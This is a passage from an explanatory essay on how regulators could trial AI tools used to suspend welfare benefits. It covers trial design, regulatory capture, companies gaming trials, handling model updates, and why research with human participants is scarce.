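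Delay is a more serious objection to a trial when the tool is good. If a tool would prevent 50 households a month from having their payments wrongly suspended, a four-month trial without it would leave 200 households unprotected. Nobody knows in advance that the tool is good, but a regulator can reduce the harm from waiting by allowing early use where mistakes are reversible. For instance, the agency could use the tool while continuing to pay everyone under investigation.

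Testing only new tools would also favour existing practice, however bad it is. Amsterdam found that its caseworkers were biased too. A fair rule would require an agency to test its current process on the same files, and would let the agency adopt a flawed tool if it was clearly better than that process.

Many public bodies couldn't run any of this themselves. Migineishvili and colleagues note that US state policymakers set up committees partly because they often lack the technical expertise and resources to develop rules for AI. A national testing body could keep a bank of files with known answers and lend staff to small agencies. Crootof and colleagues accept that regulating a human in the loop properly may sometimes not be worth the effort. They suggest other ways to serve the same aims. For example, audits could check accuracy, published reasons could justify decisions, and a right to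 contest decisions could protect people's dignity.

A testing body could fall under the influence of the companies it tests, a problem known as *regulatory capture*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the objectives of the state's AI office as observing and learning, protecting the public, and fostering innovation. Officials told the medical board that the state had no financial interest in any company's success. Even if that is true, an office that wants innovative pilots to succeed has a reason to interpret ambiguous results favorably. Having different people recruit companies and judge the results would help, as would publishing the data.

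Companies could also get a poor system through a required trial by choosing their best staff, planting easy errors, or repeating the trial until it went well. If a poor system had a 20% chance of passing each time, five attempts would give it a 67% chance of passing at least once. A public register that listed every trial before it began would reveal repeated attempts. The testing body should also choose the participants and keep the files with planted errors secret.

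Frequent model updates are the hardest practical problem, because a provider may change its model several times before a trial of the first version ends. Htin suggests borrowing from the FDA, which lets makers of medical devices submit a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, their risks and how it will test them. The benefits tool's provider could run the 400 trial files through each new version. If the outputs barely changed, the earlier result would probably still hold, but if many changed, the tool would need another trial with caseworkers.

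Even an improved model can need new testing with people, because rarer errors are harder to notice and caseworkers may check less carefully. A provider that can't say when its model changes shouldn't supply a model for decisions to suspend benefits. For the same reason, Nolla should return to the first stage in Utah if it switches to a substantially new model.

### Why so little of this research exists

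Nobody yet knows how well a pass in a trial like this predicts a caseworker's performance a year later. Researchers have also rarely randomised conditions that managers control, such as minutes per file, and measured how many errors reviewers then caught in real work. Without such studies, a regulator has to set caseloads largely by judgement.

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about why studies with human participants are so rare. The respondents valued this kind of research more than they practised it. They rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money and participants. One interviewee had designed a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI, but lost the grant. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000.

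Professional incentives also discourage research on people. Some supervisors steered their students away from it, and researchers in companies and nonprofits often had no ethics board to approve a study. Bo and colleagues recruited mostly through one conference, and the people who agreed to an interview were probably more interested in human research than most. Their respondents also worked on many subjects besides decision tools. Still, the difference in cost is large enough to explain much of the reluctance to study people. Bo and colleagues warn against "human-washing", in which researchers add a few participants to make a technical study look more valid.

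A regulator could gather some of the missing evidence by making participation in a trial a condition of approval. If 30 welfare offices wanted the same tool, the regulator could allow 17 minutes per file in a random half of them and 25 minutes in the rest, plant the same test files in every office, and compare the results after a year.
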